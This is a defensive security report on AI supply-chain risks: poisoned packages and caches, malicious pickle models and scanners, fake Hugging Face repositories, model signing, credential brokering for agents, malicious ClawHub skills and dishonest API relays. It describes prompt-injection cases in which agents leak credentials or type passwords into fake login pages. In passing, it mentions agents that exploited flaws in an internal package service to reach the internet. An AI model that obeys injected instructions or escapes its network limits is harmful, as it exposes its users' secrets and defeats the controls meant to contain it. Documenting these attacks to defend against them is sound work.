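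The image's name and the cache's address were correct throughout. A machine that requested the image by its hash would have detected the difference, provided that it calculated the hash itself and got the expected value from somewhere other than the cache. A machine that uses a hash has to trust only the source of that hash, instead of every service between itself and the publisher, as it would with a name.

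The flaw, CVE-2026-66384, has a severity score of 5.3 out of 10. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), this is because an attacker needs a login, the attack is difficult, and the flaw neither reveals data nor stops the service, although the possible damage to stored data is rated high. CISA has put the flaw on its list of those that attackers are known to have used, according to stack.watch's *Auth Write Outside Docker Cache Path in JFrog Artifactory* (2026). A company that patches the highest scores first might have left it unpatched for weeks.

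JFrog fixed it in August, but other flaws of this type are likely. MITRE's *Potential package cache integrity issue in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), published on the same day, records another case in which Artifactory didn't properly check that data was authentic. AVID, a database of flaws that affect AI systems, lists another, from 2024, that could also let an attacker poison the cache. Checking hashes on the receiving machine protects against all three, even if nobody knows about them in advance.

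A package cache also has to process some of the files it stores. On 13 July the agents took over Artifactory by getting it to process a malicious Ruby package, and so obtained its signing key. Checking hashes on the receiving machines would not have prevented the takeover.

### Waiting before installing a new release

Companies can set their package installers to ignore any version published within the last few days, which gives other people time to find the bad releases. PyPI calls this waiting period a dependency cooldown and uses three days as its example. The Python installers uv and pip both support this, and it works best as a setting for the whole machine because developers will forget to add it to individual projects.

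A three-day wait would have been more than enough to avoid most of the cases above. Among the 2026 PyPI cases covered here, Telnyx took the longest to block, at 3 hours and 42 minutes, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them all. Waiting benefits build pipelines most. Someone who installs the latest version once a day, at a random hour, had about an 11% chance of installing the bad LiteLLM release (152 minutes out of 1,440) and a 2% chance of installing the first bad Agent Framework release. A pipeline that installs the latest version every 15 minutes would have installed both.

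Waiting to install a new package doesn't protect against malware that stays hidden for longer than the wait. The MALFEX packages would have passed a three-day or even a three-month rule. An attacker who knows that many companies wait three days can write code that does nothing for a week. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reports on malware from December that stays locked until the right Python dependencies are installed. A scanner that tests a package in an otherwise empty environment could presumably miss it.

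If everyone waited three days before installing new releases, some malware would probably be discovered later, but most of it would still be found. Nobody would be infected on the first day, so no infected users could report the malware then. The LiteLLM case suggests that losing user reports could matter, since PyPI received 13 from concerned users. But security companies' scanners installed mlflow-ui within minutes, even though it had no known ordinary users. Relying on infected users to detect malware also means that people are harmed before it is found.

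The main drawback of waiting is that it delays security fixes. Suppose a company installs 20 security fixes a year. A three-day wait leaves it exposed to known flaws for an extra 60 days in total, counting each flaw separately, and a two-week wait for an extra 280. Among the attacks in the table for which the time is known, a two-week wait wouldn't have stopped any more than a three-day wait. A few days therefore seems about right, and companies should have a good reason for waiting much longer.

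Security fixes can also skip the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose package updates automatically, exempt them by default. The exemption should depend on a public security advisory that names the fixed version, because an attacker with a maintainer's token can describe any release as an urgent fix. The Artifactory fix warranted skipping the wait, because attackers had already exploited the flaw by the time JFrog announced the fix. Both uv and pip let users override the rule for a single installation.

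### Installing without secrets or network access

Some malicious packages will get through, so it matters what data their code can read and where it can send that data. The security company's scanner that installed mlflow-ui was meant to run malware, but it held credentials for a live database. Anthropic believes the company treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The other 14 systems ran the same package, and Anthropic reports no stolen credentials from them.

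An ordinary company can apply the same lesson by splitting its build pipeline into separate jobs. One job downloads the packages and checks their hashes. Another builds and tests the software, with no credentials and no outbound access. A third publishes the result using a credential that the other two can't access, and it doesn't install or run any of the project's packages. Each job should start on a clean machine, because malicious code from the second job may otherwise still be there when the third begins.

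Blocking npm's installation scripts protects only during installation. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of recorded downloads that kept its malicious code out of those scripts and ran it during normal use. Tests also run a package's code, so they need the same isolation as installation. Developers who need real credentials for a test should use ones that give access only to a test account.

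Cutting a build machine off from the network is hard because installing packages requires network access. An internal package service usually solves this, since the machine then needs to reach only that service. OpenAI used such a service, but its agents exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, so the service also needs its own short list of permitted destinations.

Finished software is even harder to protect, because an AI application has to hold its keys and contact a model provider while it runs, and every library in it can usually read those keys. Narrow credentials and a list of allowed destinations limit what a malicious library can do, but they don't stop it from misusing the access the application needs.

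### Publishing without stored tokens

Anyone who publishes packages also has to protect the people who install them. For years, publishers usually stored a long-lived PyPI token in the build pipeline's settings, and the attackers who hit LiteLLM and Telnyx needed only to copy one.

Trusted publishing is PyPI's version of workload identity. The maintainer tells PyPI once which repository and release job may publish the package, and that job gets a short-lived token each time it runs. PyPI accepts identity statements from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. LiteLLM and Telnyx both switched after the attacks. A maintainer who switches should also revoke the old tokens.

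Trusted publishing moves the risk to the repository and its release job. The ChainDrop attackers began with GitHub accounts, and someone who controls a maintainer's account may be able to change the code and release it through the project's own release job. Since 2024, PyPI has required two-factor authentication for everyone who publishes. It recommends the same for maintainers' code-hosting and email accounts, preferably with a hardware key, which users can't give away on a fake login page.

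GitHub can also hold each release until a person approves it. If the approver must be someone other than the person who started the release, an intruder needs two accounts instead of one. Many packages have only one maintainer, but a lone maintainer who has to approve each release would still notice one they hadn't started, unless the intruder already has their account.

The release job needs protection from strangers' input as well. Some pipelines run automatically when anyone proposes a change, and a few of them have access to the project's credentials when they do. Others insert the proposal's title into a command, so an attacker can write a title containing instructions that the pipeline then runs. PyPI advises against using pull_request_target, GitHub's riskiest trigger of this kind, and recommends Zizmor, a free tool that looks for such mistakes.

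### What an attestation can prove

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and how a package was built. PyPI can publish one with each release uploaded through trusted publishing. The attestation links the package's hash to the repository and release job that produced it, so a user can tell whether a file came from the project's usual pipeline or from someone's laptop.

This would expose an attacker who uploads a file directly with a stolen old token, because the file would have no attestation. But the user has to know to expect one. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted trusted publishing only after the attacks, so a missing attestation in March would have looked normal. It is sensible to reject a release if earlier versions had attestations and the new one doesn't, or if the repository or release job has changed without explanation. Some changes will be innocent, such as a project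 moving to a new organisation, and a person will have to check those.

An attestation proves only where a package was built, so an attacker who controls the pipeline can publish a malicious package with a valid attestation. An attestation wouldn't have made mlflow-ui trustworthy either, because anyone can create a repository and publish from it with a valid attestation. The user still has to decide whether that repository is the right one.

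## Checking models and datasets before loading them

A company that downloads a model has to decide whether the repository is the right one, as it does with a package, and how to open the file. It has to make both decisions before loading the model, because some models run code on the company's machine as they load.

### Why a model file can be a program

In memory, a trained model consists of many Python objects, such as layers, which hold numbers and refer to one another. Pickle saves this structure as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program loads the file, Python follows the instructions in order and keeps the unfinished parts on a stack, a pile that each instruction can add items to or take items from.

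Most of the instructions do harmless things, such as adding a number to a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) identifies three kinds that can be dangerous. Import instructions fetch a function or class by name from the software on the machine. Invocation instructions run what the file has fetched, using values the file supplies. Alteration instructions change existing objects, including some outside the model. A legitimate model needs these instructions to create its layers, but an attacker can use them to fetch and run a function that runs operating system commands.

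Python runs each instruction in a pickle file as it reads it, so malicious instructions near the start take effect even if the rest of the file is damaged and loading fails. Pickle can also be hard to spot because PyTorch, a popular library for building models, puts it inside a container file with a different name.

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to avoid this danger. A safetensors file has a header of at most 100 MB that describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). It contains no instructions, so the user's own software determines what to build from the numbers. GGUF, a format often used to run language models on personal computers, also holds data instead of instructions.

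Safetensors is now the default on Hugging Face, but pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular file was downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

An earlier study, *PickleBall* (2025), found that 21% of models were available only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Qin and colleagues looked only at new repositories, and people keep downloading old ones, so the two studies don't show that pickle use has halved.

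Old pickle files are slow to disappear. Hugging Face has a tool that offers publishers a safetensors copy of their model, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 83.5% of its proposals were still waiting for acceptance. Publishers who do convert a model often keep the pickle file as well so that older programs can still load it. A company that wants only safetensors should set its software to refuse pickle, because some programs will otherwise load whichever file they find.

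### What safetensors leaves open

A model also needs code that describes how its layers fit together. Loading libraries include this code for common designs, but the publisher of a new design often puts it in the model's repository as Python files. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs those files only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), turning it on lets any Python code in the repository run on the user's machine. The setting is also used for well-known models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which is the study's example.

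Loading a model's configuration file can also run code. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described flaws in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and a Swiss university. Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors files. All three libraries passed a model's settings to Hydra, a tool that creates objects from a written description. The developers expected the description to name one of their library's own classes, but Hydra accepted the name of any function and ran it.

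The developers have fixed all three libraries, and Unit 42 had found no attacks using the flaws by December 2025. But Unit 42 also identified more than a hundred libraries that models on Hugging Face depend on, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way. Many of those probably use it safely, but a company can't tell whether a library does from the format of the model file.

Keras, another library for building models, and Skops, a tool for saving simpler ones, describe models in JSON, a text format. JSON can't run code itself, but loading it with a program that builds whatever it describes can be as dangerous as loading a pickle file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six flaws in Keras and Skops that let a crafted model run code, some even with Keras's "safe mode" on. Google's security team told the researchers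 that "models are code" and that it wouldn't treat safe mode as a security boundary. Keras and Skops have since fixed the flaws.

The name "safe mode" seems to reassure people more than it should. In a survey, 53 people who had loaded or shared models saw two versions of the same Keras program. Forty-four worried that the model could run code when safe mode was off, but only eight did when it was on. The survey was small and didn't use a random sample, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance.

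PyTorch has a stricter option, now the default, that loads only the numbers and refuses most functions. This makes loading safer, but *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026), from the network security vendor Cato Networks, reports a memory flaw that let a malicious file get past it. Companies should use the option and keep PyTorch up to date.

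Language models usually also come with a template that adds standard text around each message before the model receives it. Someone who alters the template can add their own instructions to every conversation without changing the model's weights. Neither safetensors nor a pickle scanner protects against this.

### How scanners judge a model file

A model scanner reads a file without loading it and reports anything suspicious. ModelScan, for example, has a list of forbidden functions and flags any file that refers to one. It misses dangerous functions that aren't on the list, and Python's libraries contain too many functions for anyone to list all the dangerous ones.

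Fickling instead has a list of permitted functions and flags everything else. This catches unfamiliar attacks, but it also flags almost every harmless model, because models routinely use functions from machine-learning libraries and Fickling permits only a few basic ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both kinds of list.

Qin and colleagues tested these scanners, along with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones:

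| Scanner | Method | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 833 of 1,051 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | How the file uses each function | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The percentages cover only the files that each scanner could read. PickleScan's 0% leaves out seven malicious files that none of the three older scanners could open. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe. If those seven are 8.4% of the files it read, it read about 83 of the 92 and caught about 76. A company should treat a file that its scanner can't read as having failed the check.

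Most false alarms happen because the scanners check which functions a file uses, but not how it uses them. Many object-detection models use a basic Python function that looks up an attribute by name, and so do some attacks. Among the popular files that Qin and colleagues collected, Hugging Face had labelled 21 as unsafe, and all 21 were harmless. About a third of the files with a scan result had a milder "caution" label, which is too many for the label to be much help.

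DITTO works out what the instructions would do without carrying out the risky ones. It then gives the relevant part to a language model, which judges whether it looks like ordinary model loading. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real harm. These results are impressive, though the researchers chose the test files and included two attacks they had devised themselves.

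An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that isn't much evidence that it would resist a determined attacker. For now, DITTO seems most useful for sorting through another scanner's alarms.

Other scanners run the model in an isolated environment and record what it does. One such system monitored each model's requests to the operating system, but 84% of the models it flagged were harmless, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). Ordinary loading also opens files and starts processes, so the requests alone don't reveal much. A later system, DynaHug, learns what normal loading looks like for each type of model. It monitors only loading, so it would miss code that doesn't run until someone uses the model.

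PickleBall loads the model itself and allows only the functions on its list, so it raises no alarms. It blocked the malicious files in its tests but failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models (20%). A company that can use a different model might accept that, but one that needs a particular model might turn the protection off.

As with leaked credentials, real finds are so rare that false alarms far outnumber them. MalHug, a system that searches for suspicious code, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in 7,700. At that rate, a company that takes in 200 pickle models a year would get a malicious one about once in 40 years. Each year, PickleScan would flag about 57 harmless models, and DITTO would flag one or two.

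The company's real risk is probably higher, because MalHug could count only the malware it detected and attackers try to steer people towards their models. Even so, someone who has dismissed 57 false alarms is unlikely to look closely at the next one. Avoiding pickle files works better than trying to identify the malicious ones.

### What Hugging Face's "Safe" label covers

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the most severe result. With its permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded four harmless files and seven malicious ones that used flaws made public several weeks earlier. Hugging Face labelled four of the malicious files unsafe and two safe, and never labelled the seventh because one scanner didn't finish. It also labelled two of the harmless files unsafe.

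The two malicious files labelled safe were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. The label meant only that no scanner had found anything, so one such as "not checked" would have been more accurate. The test was small and Hugging Face may have changed its scanners since, but users should still check whether any scanner supports their file's format. Of the 53 people in the survey, 39 said that scanning by a platform such as Hugging Face would make them more comfortable loading a model.

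ReversingLabs, which sells software security tools, found another gap in early 2025. PickleScan hadn't flagged two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. Both files were damaged at a point after the malicious instructions, so Python would have run the instructions before reaching the damage. In ReversingLabs' tests, PickleScan stopped with an error on such files without reporting the danger. The company calls the technique nullifAI.

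Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of receiving the report on 20 January 2025 and changed PickleScan to handle damaged files. PyTorch's usual loading function couldn't open the models as packaged, so they were probably a test of the method and may not have harmed anyone.

### Fake publishers and abandoned names

On 7 May 2026, the most prominent model on Hugging Face's trending list was a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. OpenAI had released the real model, which finds and removes personal information in text, in April, according to The Hacker News (2026). An account called Open-OSS copied its description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed malware that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts, according to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*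 (2026) by HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems.

The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence about the likes is strong, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. It gives no similar evidence about the downloads, though anyone who can create hundreds of accounts can probably also automate downloads.

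Nobody has published a count of the victims, but the number must be well below 244,000 because the malware worked only on Windows and only if the user ran the script. The false numbers helped put the repository where real users would see it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script, uploaded under another account on 24 April.

The theft didn't depend on the model's file format, so choosing safetensors wouldn't have helped someone who followed the instructions. The script also fetched its commands from another website, so a scanner couldn't have found the malware itself in the repository. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it. They should also end all browser sessions, because a stolen login cookie can let a thief in without a password or a second login check.

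Checking the account name would have exposed the fake, but a correct name isn't always enough. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), also of Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after someone deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name and upload a different model under the old address. They did this with abandoned names whose models Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to customers. When they deployed the models on those services, their code ran and gave them access to the machines.

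Users might notice that an account was deleted because their programs can no longer find the model. They are less likely to notice if the owner first moved the model to a new account, since Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Those requests keep working until someone registers the old name, and then they fetch the impostor's model.

Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names that anyone could claim. Since their report in February 2025, Google has checked daily for models with missing owners and stopped customers from deploying them. Other users still have to check their own code, including example notebooks and default settings, where old model names often remain.

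### What a model signature proves

A publisher can sign a model so that users can detect changes to it. Under the OpenSSF Model Signing standard, the publisher signs the hashes of the files in the model's folder, and the user's software checks the downloaded files against those hashes.

Many publishers use Sigstore, a free signing service, to avoid keeping a long-lived signing key that someone could steal. *Sentry* (2025) and *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describe how it works. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. A thief who takes over the account can still sign models, but the real owner could notice those signatures in the log.

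A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since someone with the signer's identity signed them. Like a package's attestation, it doesn't prove that they are harmless. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own account, so users' software should accept only signatures from the identity they expect.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) finds that publishers often sign the weights (the model's numbers) but not the templates and configuration files, which an attacker can change without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and verifying the signature before use prevents the attack the study describes.

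Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which stores the numbers less precisely to save memory. The copy is a different file, so the original signature can't verify it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem the "verifiability gap". A company can avoid it by making its own quantized copy from the signed original and signing the result.

A signature also doesn't show how the publisher trained the model. A publisher may unknowingly train a model on poisoned data that makes it misbehave on certain inputs, then sign it in good faith. Scanners that look for code don't detect the poisoning either.

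NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalogue, but users usually have to check the signatures themselves, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Red Hat offers a tool that checks them automatically before a model starts on a cluster. Until such tools are common, most signatures will protect only the few users who check them.

### An intake procedure

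A company can run each new model through these steps once, then let its other machines load only the approved copy:

1. Choose the publisher. Follow the link from the publisher's own website to its account on the hosting platform, and ignore download counts, likes and trending lists. This would have kept people away from the fake Privacy Filter.

2. Fix the exact revision by its full commit identifier. If someone takes over an abandoned account name, the new repository won't contain that commit, so the download will fail instead of fetching the impostor's model.

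3. Take the safetensors version and leave any pickle files behind. If only pickle exists, convert the model on an isolated machine and keep only the converted file.

4. Refuse remote code by default. If a model can't work without it, someone should read the Python files at the chosen revision, and again whenever the company updates them. Some models fetch their code from a second repository, which needs a fixed revision too.

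5. Scan every file, including scripts and configuration files, with a scanner that supports the format. Hold back any file that the scanner flags or can't read until someone can explain why.

6. Load the model first on an isolated machine with no credentials and no outbound access. Run some typical inputs as well, since some malicious code waits until someone uses the model. The malware in the Privacy Filter case looked for signs of a test environment, so a quiet result isn't proof of safety.

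7. Check the publisher's signature if there is one, then record the hash of every file. Copy the approved files to the company's own storage, and have each machine check the hashes before loading them.

Choosing a fixed revision and refusing remote code take only a few minutes, so even a small team can do both for every model. Reading custom code takes much longer, and a team without time for it should choose a different model or keep the one with custom code on the isolated machine. Teams should also update their loading software, because a flaw like those in NeMo and PyTorch can make even an approved format dangerous.

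Datasets need similar checks. Some come with a loading script, and Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research that found several malicious scripts on Hugging Face. A company can avoid these scripts by choosing datasets stored as plain tables. NumPy files, which hold arrays of numbers, can contain pickled data, but NumPy has a restricted mode that refuses to load it.

Some dataset formats also let a file refer to data stored elsewhere, as the crafted dataset at Hugging Face did in July. The company should open such files on a machine that holds no sensitive data, and allow references only to locations it has approved. It should also scan datasets for other people's credentials before storing or sharing them, and report any it finds to the service that issued them.

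## Giving AI agents accounts, tools and add-ons safely

A company can check every package and model its AI agent uses and still lose credentials because of something the agent reads. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page both as text, so it can mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. A model without tools will usually just give a bad answer, but an agent that holds credentials and can run commands may carry out the instruction with its owner's access.

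GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how an AI agent in a build pipeline could leak credentials. An attacker writes an instruction into a bug report on a public repository. The agent reads the report, searches the machine's configuration files and logs for credentials, and posts what it finds in a public comment. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company or a flaw in its software.

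### How often agents obey

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it. One of its steps was to read the employee's cloud keys and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The instruction came from Claude's own user, so there was little to mark it as an attack, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. It concludes that only limits on which files Claude could read and where it could send data would have reliably protected the keys.

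Models do better when the instruction comes from a web page or a file. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first try and 5–6% of the time after 100 tries by an attacker who adjusted each attempt. Newer models may resist better. But filing 100 bug reports takes an attacker almost no effort, and a 5% chance of losing an administrator's key is far too high.

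Agents also type passwords into fake login pages. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models account details for 15 fictional services and sent them emails with links to real and fake sites. Every model gave away some details, even when its only task was to sort an inbox. A list of genuine addresses, with an instruction to check them, helped most models leak less and complete more real logins when the user had asked them to log in.

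Some of the fake emails concerned a real need, such as an unpaid bill. The best model ignored the fake link and logged in at the genuine site in 27.7% of these cases, and the worst never did. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-luna, which are no longer the newest. Even so, ordinary software can compare a web address with a list without error, so there's little reason to leave this check to a model.

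### Where an agent's secrets lie

Most agents get their keys from environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) or configuration files. On GitHub's build machines, every program can normally read both. An audit reported in *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on securing agents in healthcare, found keys in start-up files, in configuration files that any user of the machine could read, and in the agents' working folders. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps login details in a file on the user's computer, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*. The counts from public GitHub showed that the settings for connected tools often contain keys too.

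Keys also get into the model's context, which is all the text it is processing, including files and tool output. Chen and colleagues attribute 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found in agent skills to debugging messages. When a skill prints a key, the key goes to the model company and often into a saved history, whereas a key printed while testing an ordinary program usually appears only on the developer's own screen.

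*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* points out that many of these systems are designed to store and retrieve text, so nobody can easily tell how far a key has spread. Someone who finds a working key in an agent's history should therefore replace it, as with any other leak, even if the history is private.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The simplest way to give an agent access to an account or tool is to give it a key, but the agent then "can both use and reveal the same bearer credential" (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026, *CapSeal*). Narrowing the key's scope limits the damage from a leak but doesn't prevent one.

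A second way is to issue a new key for each task and let it expire soon afterwards. Anthropic does this in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer). The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a session token with fewer permissions. The user can cancel this token without replacing their own credentials.

The same idea works when one agent passes part of a job to another. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a program that exchanges the first agent's token for a narrower one at each handover. Ordinary code checks the tokens, so hostile instructions to an agent can't change the result of the check. In tests, the program stopped four kinds of attack, including token theft, that all succeeded without it. But it was a prototype of only about 160 lines, and a full system would have more places for mistakes.

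The third way is to keep the key from the agent and have a separate program add it to the agent's requests. In Docker's version, the agent runs in a container and has only a placeholder for the key. When the agent sends a request, a program outside the container intercepts it, looks up the real key for that service, adds it and sends the request on.

The agent must not be able to read the go-between's files or bypass it. If both run on one computer, an isolated environment has to separate them, and the go-between has to be the agent's only route to the network, according to documentation from Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists similar products from Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain, so most companies won't need to write their own.

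| What goes wrong | Agent has a long-lived key | Agent has a one-hour key | Go-between adds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger finds the agent's log a month later | The key still works | The key has expired | The log contains a placeholder |
| A hostile page gets the agent to send its key away | The thief can use it until someone revokes it | The thief has up to an hour | The thief gets a placeholder |
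| A hostile page gets the agent to delete files it is allowed to delete | The files are gone | The files are gone | The files are gone, unless the go-between refuses deletions |

A go-between therefore stops an attacker from taking the key away, but not from using it through the agent. *Caging the Agents* recommends that the go-between also limit the number, size and destinations of requests. CapSeal goes further by offering the agent a fixed set of narrow actions instead of general access to a service. This is safer, but someone has to define each action in advance, so it suits routine jobs better than open-ended ones.

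A go-between also collects many keys in one place. Companies often run LiteLLM, the library that attackers poisoned in March, as a shared server that holds their keys to several AI services. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a flaw in LiteLLM let any logged-in user make the server send those keys to an address they chose. The developers released fixes on 9 August 2026. Companies need to update a go-between as promptly as they would a password manager.

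I would combine the last two where possible, with the go-between holding short-lived keys of narrow scope.

### The Codex token flaw

On 30 March 2026 BeyondTrust, which sells identity and access security, described a flaw in Codex that could expose a user's GitHub token. For each task, Codex starts a container and uses a short-lived GitHub token to copy the user's repository into it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), Codex's setup used the name of the repository's branch (one of several parallel versions of the code) without checking it properly. An attacker could therefore put a command in the branch name, and that command would run in the container and could read the token.

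The fault was in the ordinary code around the language model, so a model that was better at spotting hostile instructions wouldn't have helped. An attacker who could create branches in a shared project could have targeted everyone who used Codex on it, and could have made the branch name look normal on screen.

The token's short life didn't prevent the theft either. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the researchers automated the attack to use the token before it expired. A go-between would have kept the token out of the container, but the attacker's command could still have sent requests through the go-between until the task ended.

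BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI released a first fix a week later. By 30 January it had strengthened the checks and reduced what the tokens could access. It also shortened their lifetime.

Other coding agents have had similar problems with repository files. In August 2025, Check Point Research found that the command-line version of Codex could run commands supplied by a project's files. OpenAI fixed the flaw within two weeks. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, starting Claude Code in a repository with a malicious settings file was enough. Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before reading such settings, but it's still safer to open an unfamiliar repository in a container without credentials.

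### Malicious skills on ClawHub

People also install hostile instructions themselves, as add-ons. OpenClaw is a free personal agent that became popular in early 2026, and its users share add-ons called skills on a site called ClawHub. At first, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there. According to Unit 42, a skill can use everything the agent can, including accounts the agent has already logged in to.

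The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on the site at the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from one campaign. Most had professional-looking instructions that told the user to first install another program, which was malware that stole passwords and keys. As with the fake Privacy Filter, the malware was on another site, so a file scanner could not check it. Two other skills hid malicious code among working functions, and the code ran during normal use. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file to the attacker.

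Later reports give different totals:

| Source | Date | Malicious skills | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Start of February 2026 | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on the site |
| VPNCentral | 5 February | 1,184 | Packages linked to 12 accounts |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | A site that had grown to over 10,700 skills |
| Acronis | Later in 2026 | 575 | Skills published by 13 accounts |

Acronis, which sells security and backup software, counted the malicious skills by publisher. SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* rounds its total to "close to 600", while Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* gives the exact number, 575. One account published 334 of the skills and another published 199. The 334 are probably nearly the same skills as the 335 in Koi's main campaign, since both companies describe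 the same Mac malware from the same server. The second account would then explain most of the difference between the two companies' totals, 341 and 575. Adding those totals would count many skills twice.

The figure in VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* is harder to explain because it is more than three times Koi's count from a few days earlier. The higher figure may include several versions of the same skill, or skills that ClawHub had already removed.

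Koi's two counts suggest that the share of skills that were malicious fell from about 12% to under 8%, even though the number of malicious skills more than doubled. Neither percentage measures a user's chance of infection, which depends on which skills they choose and whether they follow the instructions.

### Services that relay model requests

Many developers send their agent's requests through a relay, an outside service that passes them on to a model company. Relays can be cheaper than buying access directly, and some work in countries the model company doesn't serve. But a relay has to decrypt each message before passing it on. It can therefore read the developer's code and any keys in the agent's context, as *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains. It can also change the model's reply, including the commands the agent is about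 to run.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and three other organisations, bought access to 28 relays from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account with each relay and sent coding tasks through it from an isolated agent. The agent ran every command that came back while the researchers monitored its files and network connections. They also let the relays see AWS honeytokens and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

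| What the relay did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a command or package with an attacker's | 1 | 8 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

Some later papers report 18 relays that abused credentials, which is the sum of the last two rows. The real number could be higher, because a relay that saved a key for later use wouldn't have been counted.

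The results don't show that paid relays are safer. One of the 28 paid relays altered a reply, which is a higher rate than eight of the 400 free ones, though the paid group is too small for a reliable comparison. Even if paid relays stole keys as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would include none that stole keys about 30% of the time.

Testing a relay before using it doesn't help much either. One of the malicious relays behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another altered commands only when the agent was working on certain kinds of project and running commands without asking its user for approval.

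An honest relay may also buy its access from a dishonest one, and its customers can't tell. The researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in places that relay operators visit, and set up poorly protected relays of their own. Both soon carried other people's traffic. The decoy relays received 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for permission, so a dishonest operator could have run commands on the user's machine just by changing a reply.

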